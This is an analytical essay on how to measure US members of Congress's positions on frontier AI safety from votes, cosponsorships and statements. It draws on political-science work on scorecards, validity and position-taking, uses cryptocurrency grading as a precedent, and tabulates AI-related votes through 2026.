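# Measuring legislators' positions on AI safety from votes and statements

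## What a legislator's public record consists of

Voters, campaign groups and researchers who want to know where a legislator stands on an issue can't observe what the legislator thinks. They work instead from the public record, which includes votes, bills, letters, speeches, posts and anything else the legislator has said or done publicly. Measuring a position means turning that record into a judgement or a number that allows fair comparison between legislators. The US Congress has held decades of votes on taxes and abortion but hardly any on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, so anyone who wants to measure positions on AI safety has to ask whether the rest of the record can make up for the lack of votes.

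Frontier AI risk is the risk of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, either because people misuse them (for example, to design a biological weapon) or lose control of them. It is one part of AI politics, which also covers faked images, children's use of chatbots, lost jobs and data centres' electricity use.

A member of Congress could have said a great deal about frontier AI by early December 2026 without once voting on it on the floor. Around the end of February, the bill-tracking firm Legis1, in *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*, counted 145 AI bills in the 119th Congress, the two-year term that began in January 2025. One had passed. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. Many AI bills also have little to do with catastrophe. The law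 firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes bills on fake sexual images and on Medicare payments for algorithm-based health services. Bills on frontier risk had not reached the floor either. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three Senate proposals and no timetable for a vote on any of them. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills, two of them new that week and one of those still a discussion draft. State legislatures have been more active, passing a record number of AI-related bills according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so some of the votes that Congress lacks exist there.

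### How a bill comes to a vote

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, and the chamber then usually refers it to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on. The chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones get attention, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. The committee may hold a hearing, where members question invited witnesses. To move a bill forward, it holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments, vote on them, and finally vote on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that last vote.

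A reported bill goes on a calendar, and many bills stay there until the Congress ends. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. They bring up most of these under "suspension of the rules", which allows forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting, so it suits bills with broad support. For the rest, the Rules Committee, which has nine majority members and four minority members, writes a special rule that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. The House votes on the rule, then often on amendments, then typically on a minority motion to send the bill back to committee, and then on passage. One bill can therefore produce several votes, some of them on procedure.

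The Senate majority leader has weaker tools. The Senate takes up a bill if no senator objects or if it votes to do so, and a minority can delay a final vote by prolonging debate. Ending debate requires a motion signed by sixteen senators, a wait of two session days, and usually sixty votes. A senator can also place a "hold" on a bill by telling the leader in advance that he or she would object. A hold can keep the bill off the floor, at least for a while, without any vote.

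Sponsors of AI bills face these obstacles. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same day, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters he saw no proposal far enough along to get a vote (Mollenkamp and Behrmann, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, Roll Call). In February, House leaders had put a bill on the floor schedule that would give small businesses access to AI tools. In late September, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

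Vote selection, the process by which some questions reach a recorded vote and others do not, begins with a small number of chairs and leaders. A backbencher who has never voted on a frontier AI bill may never have had the chance to. The chairs and leaders will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Bills also die at the end of each Congress, so supporters of the 2026 bills will have to reintroduce them and collect cosponsors again.

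### The traces a member leaves

A recorded vote, or roll call, is one for which the chamber publishes each member's choice by name. House members mostly cast theirs electronically, while in the Senate a clerk calls the roll. The Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present demand a recorded vote. Without such a demand, the chamber can settle a question by voice vote, in which members call out aye or no together, the presiding officer judges which side has it, and nobody records individual choices. When the Senate passes something by unanimous consent, the record contains only the fact that no senator objected. Committees also take recorded votes during markups, and the committee report that often accompanies a bill to the floor includes them. These votes can be informative on a new issue, but they cover only that committee's members.

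A member can support a bill that has no prospect of a vote by cosponsoring it, which means adding his or her name to it. Sponsors often recruit the first cosponsors before introduction, through "Dear Colleague" letters that circulate among members' offices. A comparison of two versions of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of frontier AI developers, shows a change in sponsors but not the reason for it. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after its contents had appeared in a longer discussion draft. The July version would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, meaning that federal law would have overridden them. Trahan's later revision left stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte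 was not formally on it, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two were still talking.

The record also includes letters to agencies and companies, questions at hearings, floor speeches, press conferences, newsletters and social media posts. These are plentiful, and legislators can use them to take positions without a vote. On September 15, 2026 alone, according to Roll Call, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, called from the Senate floor for strong federal standards and independent testing. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected President Trump's description of the issue as a "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry. Hearing questions are harder to interpret, because a member can ask a witness about loss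 of control without saying how likely it is.

### Scorecards and ideal points

Two kinds of measure are most often used to summarise such records. One is the scorecard, in which a group chooses a set of votes or other acts, decides which side of each it favours, and scores each legislator by the percentage on which they agreed with the group. A senator who sided with the group on six of eight votes scores 75. Scorecards are widespread. For *In defense of the lowly scorecard*, Chand, Schreckhise and Parry (2014) gathered 105,893 ratings of US senators that 249 organisations had issued over six Congresses, from 1999 to 2010. The groups' methods varied, and some counted cosponsorships as well as votes. Certain charities printed only plus and minus marks because they feared that a score would look like electioneering and make them lose their tax status, so the researchers had to calculate those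 percentages themselves.

An ideal point is a legislator's place on a scale, estimated by fitting a statistical model to votes or other acts. Researchers don't have to judge beforehand which side of a vote is the good one. The model places members who tend to vote together close together, and researchers then have to work out what the scale stands for. In Congress, it is usually something close to left and right.

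Campaign groups use ratings to decide whom to help with money and volunteers and whom to oppose, and donors can do the same. Researchers use both kinds of measure to study what influences legislators, and sometimes to study the groups themselves. Chand and his co-authors, for example, treated each rating as evidence of how satisfied an organisation was with the Senate. Ordinary voters mostly rely on a looser impression. Ansolabehere and Jones found in a 2005 national survey that most people had some idea of how their representative had voted on key decisions, and that people who believed their representative had voted as they would have done approved more of the representative's work.

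### Position-taking

David Mayhew's classic book *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) addresses why members leave so many of these traces. Mayhew, a political scientist, argued that members' wish to win the next election explains much of what they do. He sorted the activities that help them into three kinds: advertising their names, claiming credit for benefits, and position-taking, which he defined as "the public enunciation of a judgmental statement" on anything likely to interest political actors. Roll call votes, speeches, letters and petition signatures all count as position-taking. Mayhew leaned towards counting the introduction of bills as well. He cites one House member who introduced about sixty a year and liked being able to say, when pressed, that he had introduced a bill on the matter years ago.

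In Mayhew's account, voters can seldom tell who caused a law to pass, so on large questions they judge members by whether they said the right thing. Mayhew later wrote, in a passage quoted by Highton and Rocca (2005) in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, that "politicians often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects". A senator can therefore gain from a bill to ban superintelligence even if the bill never advances.

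The size of the reward is uncertain. Mayhew thought the effect very hard to measure, and the evidence he collected is mixed. House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater, their party's presidential candidate in 1964, lost more ground that year than Republicans who had not signed. *Position-Taking and Electoral Accountability in the U.S. House of Representatives* later tested individual roll calls and found that some visibly affected election results and others did not. Mayhew's argument probably requires only that members believe their positions matter, and he had no doubt that members believe this.

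Members also tailor their words to the audience. Mayhew describes offices that kept two form letters on a controversial issue, one for constituents in favour and one for those against, written so as not to contradict each other directly. He thought roll calls limited this freedom because no member could avoid making a record on hundreds of issues, although a member could still vote one way on sending a bill back to committee and the other way on passage. Members have mostly not faced roll calls that would commit them to a position on frontier AI, so they have been able to speak, sign letters and sponsor bills without that constraint.

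### What one can infer from the record

Saying that a senator "is worried about AI" conflates the senator's private belief, public stance and likely future vote. The private belief is what the senator actually thinks about the danger. The stance is the position the senator takes in public on a defined question, such as whether the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. The likely future vote is a forecast of how the senator will vote on a particular text on a particular day.

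A legislator's public stance can easily differ from their convictions. In 1973 seventy-six senators backed a measure to deny the Soviet Union trade concessions until it let Jews emigrate without heavy exit fees. One senator told a reporter that signing offended nobody, while not signing might offend some voters at home. Signing for that reason is good evidence of a public stance but not of conviction. Votes can mislead too. Roll Call noted that the preemption clause in the July FRONTIER Act had made the bill unpopular with some AI safety advocates and certain Democrats, so a member who took catastrophic risk very seriously might have voted against it. A forecast also has to account for party leaders and the president, whose veto Congress rarely overrides.

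Readers can check a claim about a legislator's stance against what the legislator has said and signed, and a forecast against the eventual vote. They have no comparable way to check a claim about private belief, short of a leaked conversation or a candid memoir, so a measure built from public acts should not be presented as a measure of private belief.

Any measure has to be reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. If two teachers mark the same essay and one gives it a B and the other a D, the marking is unreliable. A measure is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A written test on road signs may give the same result every time and still be a bad way to find out whether somebody can drive.

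For legislators, the second standard is usually harder to meet. If a researcher counted every attack on an AI company as a sign of concern about frontier risk, two assistants could agree on nearly every count. But Hashim and colleagues describe a series of hearings in the first days of December 2026 where members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, over whether the company's chips had been reaching China. Those attacks would raise each member's count, but they have no bearing on whether the member thinks advanced AI could escape human control.

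## Deciding which position to measure, and whether there is one

A research assistant who counts attacks on Nvidia as concern about frontier risk has the concept wrong, and counting more carefully won't help. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier 2001) gives political scientists a way to catch this kind of mistake early by dividing the path from an idea to a number into four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people commonly understand by a term such as "democracy" or "AI safety". The researcher chooses one of those meanings and spells it out, which gives the systematized concept. The third level is the indicators, which are the rules for scoring observations, such as how to code a floor speech. The fourth is the scores themselves. Researchers also work back up from the scores. If a coding rule gives a senator an absurd score, the rule may need changing,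 or the definition may have been confused from the start.

For Adcock and Collier, validity is about whether the scores capture the chosen definition. Suppose a study gives Mexico before 2000 a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy, and a reader objects. The objection is about validity if the reader thinks 5 is wrong given how the study defines democracy. A reader who thinks the study has left out something essential to democracy is disputing the concept, which is a separate argument. Measures of legislators' positions on AI safety will meet the same kinds of objection. A parents' group may be annoyed that a senator who fought for limits on chatbots gets no credit in a measure of frontier risk. The researcher can defend the choice by explaining what the measure is for, but shouldn't claim that frontier risk is what "AI safety" really means.

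A one-sentence definition is rarely enough. When researchers write out what a concept includes and how it differs from related concepts, they sometimes find that they have several concepts. For example, some scholars of democracy treat majority rule and minority rights as parts of one concept, while others treat them as two.

### Five questions about AI

"AI safety", as people in Congress use the phrase, covers at least five questions:

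1. Does the member think catastrophic AI risk is real?
2. Does the member support binding legal duties on frontier developers?
3. Should federal law preempt state AI laws?
4. What should the United States do about competition with China?
5. What should it do about AI's other harms, such as those to children, jobs and communities near data centres?

Members combine the answers in many ways. Senator Tillis, who rejected the word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry, seems to accept that there is a danger but to be much less keen on legal duties. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants federal legislation to require a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more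 broadly. Lieu and Sanders both favour binding duties, but a measure that gave them the same score would miss a large difference between them.

A count of "pro-safety" bills can mix positions on different issues. In the autumn of 2025, Senator Hawley introduced a bill with Blumenthal to make developers of advanced AI submit to federal risk evaluations, another with Blumenthal to keep AI companions away from minors, and one with the Democrat Mark Warner to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. He would get three points, though only the risk evaluation bill is much evidence of his position on frontier risk. A colleague who had signed only the other two would score two-thirds as high as Hawley without having taken any position on frontier risk.

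Concern about China causes a different problem, because it can lead a member to support or oppose AI regulation. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act of 2025 would require exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. A member could cosponsor it to hold back China's military, or because tracking chips might one day help enforce limits on dangerous AI. Another member could cite China as the reason not to burden American developers.

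Two imaginary senators show what an average does to all this.

| | Senator A | Senator B |
|---|---|---|
| Says catastrophic risk is real | Yes | No |
| Backs binding duties on frontier developers | Yes | No |
| Opposes preemption | No | Yes |
| Backs tighter chip controls on China | No | Yes |
| Backs bills on children, jobs or data centres | No | Yes |
| "AI safety" score | 40 | 60 |

Senator B, who dismisses the danger and opposes regulating frontier developers, scores as the more pro-safety of the two. The coding contains no errors, but the score measures something other than the intended position.

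### Why preemption is the hardest case

Preemption is the most tempting of the five to use as a stand-in for frontier risk, because AI safety groups have fought hard over it and members have voted on it. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1.

People opposed that moratorium for very different reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and its sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, are lists of quotations from critics. Seventeen Republican governors objected to taking away states' right to regulate. The Institute for Family Studies was worried about losing laws against pornographic deepfakes, including those of children. The Teamsters were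 concerned about workers, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was concerned partly about automated systems that deny people health care. The conservative Heritage Foundation wanted states to be able to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses".

None of the twenty quotations mentions AI escaping human control or helping somebody cause mass deaths. The closest is from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so ten years was far too long to stop states from acting. The lists are campaign material, put together to show how broad the opposition was, so we can't use them to estimate how common each reason was among senators. But they do show that we can't infer a senator's view on frontier risk from a vote against preemption.

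A vote for preemption doesn't reveal a member's position on AI safety either. The member might want a single demanding federal standard instead of fifty weaker state ones, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act paired oversight with preemption. The errors are systematic and don't cancel out. Republicans who care a lot about states' rights will tend to look more worried about AI than they are, and supporters of strong national regulation will sometimes look less worried. Adding more preemption votes would therefore make the measure more reliable but no more valid.

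### Broockman's criticism of summary scales

One possible defence of a single AI scale is that positions on related questions usually go together, so an average will be roughly right. Political scientists have long debated the same defence of left-right scales. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argued that such scales measure how consistently someone takes one side rather than what they think about any particular issue.

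In Broockman's example, scores based on two issues misrepresent both a legislator and a voter. Each item records only which side a person is on, so the legislator, who is mildly conservative on both issues, gets the most conservative score possible. The voter holds one very liberal view and one very conservative view, and is scored as a "moderate".

Broockman surveyed Americans on twelve issues, offering seven concrete policies on each, numbered from 1 (far left) to 7 (far right). The usual Democratic position was at 3 and the usual Republican position at 5. People with middling scores on a standard left-right scale were no more likely to choose moderate policies than people with extreme scores. Broockman also asked 515 respondents the same questions again about two months later. Across the two surveys, the average correlation was 0.56 between answers on the same issue and only 0.13 between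 answers on different issues. The two figures should have been similar if people's answers were just noisy expressions of a general ideology.

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, disagreed. They built a statistical model that sorts survey respondents into people whose answers fit a left-right scale, people with genuine views that don't fit one, and people who aren't paying attention. They concluded that most people who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers really are centrists. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a paper also titled *Moderates*, replied that the sorting was lopsided. The model let ideological respondents sit anywhere along a line, but put everyone with unorthodox views at a single point, as if they all held the same views. Most people are nearer to a line than to a point, so the model favoured the ideological category. In a simulation with two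 policy areas, it classified voters who were liberal on one and conservative on the other as non-ideological, but classified voters with the opposite combination as ideological moderates. The method could therefore mistake a person with strong, mixed opinions for a centrist, which was Broockman's original worry.

That dispute is about voters, and the better reply for anyone measuring Congress is that politicians are different. Broockman concedes much of this. When he gave the same questions to a group of state legislators in 2013, those who were to the left of the Democratic Party on one issue tended to be to its left on most others, so a single point was a fair summary of their views. (The legislators were a convenience sample, and Broockman presents the results as an illustration.)

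This probably does not justify a single scale for AI. Broockman's twelve issues included taxes, abortion, guns and health care, on which the parties have had well-known positions for decades. A legislator who knows nothing about a new gun bill still knows roughly where the party stands. On frontier AI, Hawley and Sanders have both pressed developers hard, and hardly anyone would place them together on a left-right scale. It is safer to score the five questions separately and then check whether the scores correlate among Republicans and among Democrats, because a correlation across the whole Congress could come entirely from the gap between the parties. If the scores do correlate within each party, merging them later is easy, whereas separate scores cannot be recovered if the questions were combined from the start.

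### A working definition

For most people who want a measure of positions on AI safety, the question about binding duties is the best one to start with. It is about public policy, members can answer it in votes as well as in words, and it doesn't require guessing at anyone's private fears. A definition might run as follows: *the extent to which a legislator publicly supports or opposes legally binding duties on developers of the most capable AI systems, where the purpose of the duties is to prevent catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control.*

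What to include:

- Votes, sponsorships, signatures and statements that take a side on mandatory testing, incident reporting, licensing, shutdown mechanisms or a government power to block a model.
- Clear rejections of such duties, which count as opposition. Praise for voluntary commitments counts as opposition only if the member wants them instead of law.

What to leave out:

- Positions on preemption, chip exports, children, jobs or data centres, unless the member connects them explicitly to duties on frontier developers.
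- Calls for unspecified "guardrails", and hearing questions that take no side.
- Votes against a bill that combines frontier duties with something else contentious, unless the member has explained the vote.

A member with no qualifying evidence goes down as missing. Putting such members in the middle of the scale would turn silence into moderation.

Some of the rules will feel harsh. LaCasse reports that Senator Amy Klobuchar told Semafor a bill she was negotiating would provide "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems". Under these rules that statement doesn't count, although sponsoring a bill with binding duties would. Lieu's call for a kill switch does count. Hawley wrote to OpenAI about "AI models going rogue" and called its conduct before a cyberattack in July 2026 "reckless", which is decent evidence that he publicly treats loss of control as a real problem.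 These statements belong in a separate measure of the first question, but his risk evaluation bill counts here.

The definition includes extent because of cases like Lieu and Sanders. Broockman's study offers a useful precedent. His research assistants catalogued the positions of senators in the 113th Congress on each issue, drew up a scale of concrete policies, tried to place all 100 sitting senators on it, and revised it wherever a common position didn't fit. They coded everyone only after these revisions. A scale for frontier AI could run from no new duties, through disclosure, mandatory testing and a power to block releases, to an outright ban on superintelligence. The order is debatable, since a member might accept a ban on some far-off system but refuse testing now. Trying to place real members on the scale would show whether the order holds.

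### Members who may not have a view

A legislator may have no position on an issue, even when the position to be measured is clearly defined. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this possibility about ordinary Americans in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers had asked the same people the same questions over several years. On some issues, so many people had switched sides, in no obvious direction, that Converse thought a large part of the public had no real opinion and was answering more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Others have since attributed some of the instability to poor measurement, and Broockman's repeat survey suggests that many people hold lasting views on individual issues.

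Converse found that the answers candidates for Congress gave on different issues were much more closely connected than voters' answers were. But he asked about the main issues of the day, which candidates had to discuss as part of their work. Until recently, few members of Congress needed to discuss the regulation of frontier models.

Some legislators more or less admit that they don't have a position. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or hardly ever used AI. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, added that she didn't think "we in Congress have gotten quite our handle on what we should do". Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI". Not using AI is weak evidence of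 not having a position, because people can want something regulated without having used it. Representative Frank Pallone didn't think he had ever used AI, but his office followed up with a statement comparing it to heroin. Hirono's and DeLauro's remarks are better evidence, though a few quotations can't show how many of their colleagues are similarly unsure.

When asked about an issue on which they have no view, voters say they don't know or pick an answer, but politicians have staff who can write a confident paragraph by the afternoon. Once published, that paragraph is a public stance, and a measure should include it. However, the stance may not last, because it came from whoever was advising the politician that week.

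Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains who that is likely to be. Culpepper studied fights over corporate takeovers and executive pay in several rich democracies. He argued that organised business usually gets what it wants when voters aren't paying attention, because politicians rely on its expertise and have little to gain from opposing it. This advantage shrinks when the public starts to care. In AI, the pressure goes in more than one direction. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI emailed a number of congressional offices urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to Punchbowl News reporting that LaCasse cites. If a dozen members had called for AI safety legislation the following week, a coder would have had trouble telling whether they were expressing their own views or responding to the email.

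Legislators probably also take positions from party leaders, although the evidence that attention and party pressure change how legislators behave is weaker than one might expect. Matsusaka (2026) compared legislators' votes on particular state laws with how their own constituents voted on the same laws in referendums. How closely the two matched was not reliably related to media attention or party pressure, and the results mostly fitted the idea that voters elect people who already think like them. This is somewhat encouraging for measuring positions on a new issue, since a legislator's general outlook may influence votes more than lobbying or fear of the next election does. But a law that reached a referendum is probably more familiar to everyone involved than a bill on AI licensing, so I wouldn't rely heavily on the finding here.

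Researchers can distinguish a member's settled position from one taken from others by checking whether the member gives the same answer to the same narrow question more than once, preferably months apart and before different audiences. The evidence is stronger if the member keeps the position after the party's line changes. If there is only one statement, the measure should show that.

### The cryptocurrency precedent

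Cryptocurrency, like AI safety, was new, technical and unfamiliar to most voters when Stand With Crypto, a well-funded advocacy group founded by the exchange Coinbase, began grading politicians on it. The group gives grades from A ("strongly supportive") to F ("strongly against") based on public statements, legislative history and answers to its questionnaire.

The group's grading method was loose, as its executive director, Logan Dobson, described it to Unchained, a crypto news site, in October 2024. Votes counted for more than statements, and formal statements for more than passing remarks, but Dobson didn't say what combination earned which grade. The group also considered reactions on social media and conversations with "key stakeholders". That September, it had given Kamala Harris a B based on a short comment at a fundraiser, then changed the grade to N/A after an outcry from crypto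 supporters.

The same letter grade could also rest on different amounts of evidence. Stand With Crypto's *Frederica Wilson* page bases the Florida congresswoman's "strongly against" rating on two statements and six House votes, all of them against bills that the group favoured. Juliana Stratton, a Senate candidate in Illinois, got an F based on one statement and no votes. The statement was a complaint about the millions that the crypto industry was spending to defeat her (White, 2026), and it contained no position on how to regulate crypto.

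House vote totals are a weak test of the grades. Fortune (2024) reported that the group counted 261 pro-crypto winners in the House after the 2024 election, and in July 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act, the industry's main bill on market regulation, by 294 to 134. Those totals could be close even if many individual grades were wrong, and most of the yes votes were Republican. A harder test is whether the grades predict the votes of House Democrats, 78 of whom voted for CLARITY and 102 for the GENIUS Act, a bill on stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value). *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that House Democrats were more likely to support the bills if they were more conservative, and more likely to support GENIUS if they represented richer districts or had received more crypto money. Each additional $1,000 was associated with a 0.2%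 increase in the odds of a yes vote on GENIUS. This doesn't show that the money bought votes, because donors like to give to people who already agree with them. But the grades are only useful if they predict votes better than party, ideology and donations already do.

Senator Angela Alsobrooks's record shows how hard the grades are to check. During her 2024 campaign, the Maryland Democrat said in Stand With Crypto's questionnaire that she had never traded crypto, and she agreed with each of the industry's talking points, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. Once elected, she cosponsored GENIUS. She voted against it in May 2025, when it stalled, as White records in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*. She voted for it in June, when it passed 68 to 30, according to White's breakdown. In September 2026 she voted against moving ahead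 with CLARITY, which she had helped negotiate.

These votes are more consistent than they look. The Senate Republican Leader's office complained that every Senate Democrat had opposed ending debate in May 2025, including some who had backed GENIUS in committee. Senator Ruben Gallego's office said he wanted more time to finish the text and was still willing to work on a bill. He too voted for GENIUS in June. A model that treated the May vote as a judgement on crypto would have misclassified both senators as opponents of it.

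The CLARITY vote is harder to reconcile with the grades. The Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. No Democrat voted to advance it, "not even the most pro-crypto among them" (Davis-Diver 2026, *The Big Crypto Whiff*). Shortly before, Stand With Crypto's *Find out where politicians stand on crypto* had listed a Democratic senator from New York with an A. The trade site CryptoDesk reported in *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026) that the sticking point was whether the bill did enough about President Trump's own crypto businesses. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) also stresses that opponents thought the rules too lenient. A senator who likes crypto could vote no for either reason. Davis-Diver also notes that Tillis switched his vote to no for procedural reasons, as senators do so that they can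 ask for another vote later.

So the A grades failed to predict the most important Senate vote on the issue, but they may still have been right about those senators' attitudes to crypto. I don't think the public record settles whether they were. A fair test would use grades fixed before the vote and compare senators within the same party, separating those graded on statements from those with a voting record. Stand With Crypto's current grades can't be tested against older votes, because the group adds votes to the grades as they happen. For example, Stand With Crypto (2025) announced in advance that it would score that June's vote to end debate on GENIUS.

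### How AI's rising profile changes old evidence

In February 2024, House leaders set up a bipartisan task force on AI, led by Obernolte and Lieu, with twelve members from each party. Its report that December had chapters on privacy, farming, health care and energy, among other topics, but none devoted to catastrophic risk. Few voters would have noticed or cared who was on the task force.

By September 2026, AI models had been involved in several cyber incidents, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction. LaCasse's sources say the resignation was a large part of why Klobuchar began working on a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. House Democrats were planning an AI committee with subpoena power. Representative Bill Foster said that for voters back home AI was "consistently one of the top issues — if not the top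 issue", but he was pushing for the committee and so had a reason to say this. Polls don't quite settle whether he was right. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a July survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers, but people can approve of a policy when a pollster describes it and never think about it again.

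The November midterms are better evidence that politicians thought voters cared about AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on AI. But they talked about lost jobs, children's chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, which all belong to the fifth question. AI has become much more salient, but it is much less clear how much more salient frontier risk has become.

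This affects how to read a member's earlier statements. A warning about loss of control in 2023 won a member few votes at the polls, so it may be a better sign of conviction than the same words in October 2026. But it is a worse guide to what the member will do now that lobbyists, party leaders and constituents are all paying attention. A member who formed a view on little information may also have changed it for good reasons. DeLauro said that "with the scare that we have out there" it had become much more important to be engaged, and it would be odd to hold her to what her office published two years before. Each item therefore needs a date, and a score should describe a stated period. Older statements should be kept as evidence of whether the position has been stable.

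The meaning of silence has also changed. In 2024, most members of Congress had said nothing about frontier AI, so a member's silence revealed almost nothing about their position. A senator on the Commerce Committee who still had not commented by the end of 2026 was more likely to be avoiding the subject, though that is not the same as opposing regulation.

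## What the recorded votes on AI reveal

By early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had voted on whether developers of the most capable AI systems should have binding legal duties to prevent catastrophic harm. Members had cast recorded votes on several other AI questions, and people with little other evidence will be tempted to use those votes to judge members' positions on AI safety. The table lists the main votes and matches each to one of the five questions about AI: the reality of catastrophic risk, binding duties, preemption, China, and other harms.

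| Date | Vote | Result | At stake | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2025 | House, Take It Down Act | 409–2, both noes Republican | Sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes | Other harms |
| May 13, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce Committee, amendment to strike the moratorium on state AI laws | Failed 24–29 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Preemption |
| May 22, 2025 | House, H.R. 1 with the moratorium inside | 215–214, one present; Republicans 215–2, Democrats 0–212 | Taxes, spending and the moratorium | Preemption, bundled |
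| July 1, 2025 | Senate, amendment to strike the moratorium | 99–1; Republicans 52–1, Democrats and allied independents 47–0 | A weaker moratorium tied to federal funds | Preemption |
| January 2026 | House, Remote Access Security Act | 369–22 | Export controls on technology that foreigners use remotely | China |
| January 21, 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee, AI OVERWATCH Act | 42–2, one present | Licences for exporting certain AI chips | China |
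| Early 2026 | House, AI for Main Street Act | 395–14 | Help with AI for small businesses | None |
| March 26, 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee, Chip Security Act | No recorded opposition | Security features against chip smuggling | China |
| June 2026 | House Science Committee, ten AI bills | At most one no on any bill | Research, training and voluntary standards | Mostly none |
| September 16, 2026 | House, Ratepayer Protection Act | 417–3 | Electricity costs of data centres | Other harms |

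Apart from H.R. 1, President Trump's large tax and spending bill, no floor vote in the table drew more than 22 noes. The Take It Down Act was the only enacted law in Steptoe's selective tracker in August 2026. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime and requires platforms to remove them. A member could vote for the law whether they thought the risks of frontier AI were urgent or imaginary. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, so there are no individual Senate votes to code.

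The electricity bill is similar. It would require state utility regulators to consider making data centres pay some of the cost of new power generation (Santaliz, 2026, *House votes to curb AI data center costs*). Republican leaders had been non-committal about a floor vote, and Trump was loudly defending data centres. Nearly every Republican voted for the bill anyway, seven weeks before an election in which electricity bills were an issue. The vote is some evidence about how members handle a local grievance, but none about their positions on catastrophic risk.

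The chip votes are better evidence, at least on China. Roll Call noted that the AI OVERWATCH Act had a prominent opponent in the White House, so the committee's Republicans had a reason to vote no, and hardly any did. But supporters defended the bill on grounds of national power, so a yes vote may not reflect concern about AI safety. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, the select committee's chair and a cosponsor of the bill, calling advanced chips "foundational to economic growth and military power." The same limitation applies to the floor vote on a bill that, according to the Congressional Record, extends export controls to remote access. This matters because a Chinese firm can rent computing power without importing a chip.

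Accounts of a committee vote can differ. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote. Rep. Bill Huizenga's office gave the result as 42 to 0 in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. These may describe different steps in the same markup, so a coder should look for the committee's own record before entering 42 yes votes. Vote dates also need checking. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) includes the H.R. 1 vote, which took place on May 22, because the House was still in the previous day's session.

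The Science Committee came closest to addressing frontier risk. One of its ten bills concerned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed that the centre also assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. The committee adopted this by voice vote, according to House Science Committee Republicans. It took recorded votes on other amendments, including two failed ones about education programmes. Compliance with its bills on documenting models and reporting flaws would be voluntary for developers, so support for them doesn't show support for binding duties.

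### How the Senate reached 99 to 1

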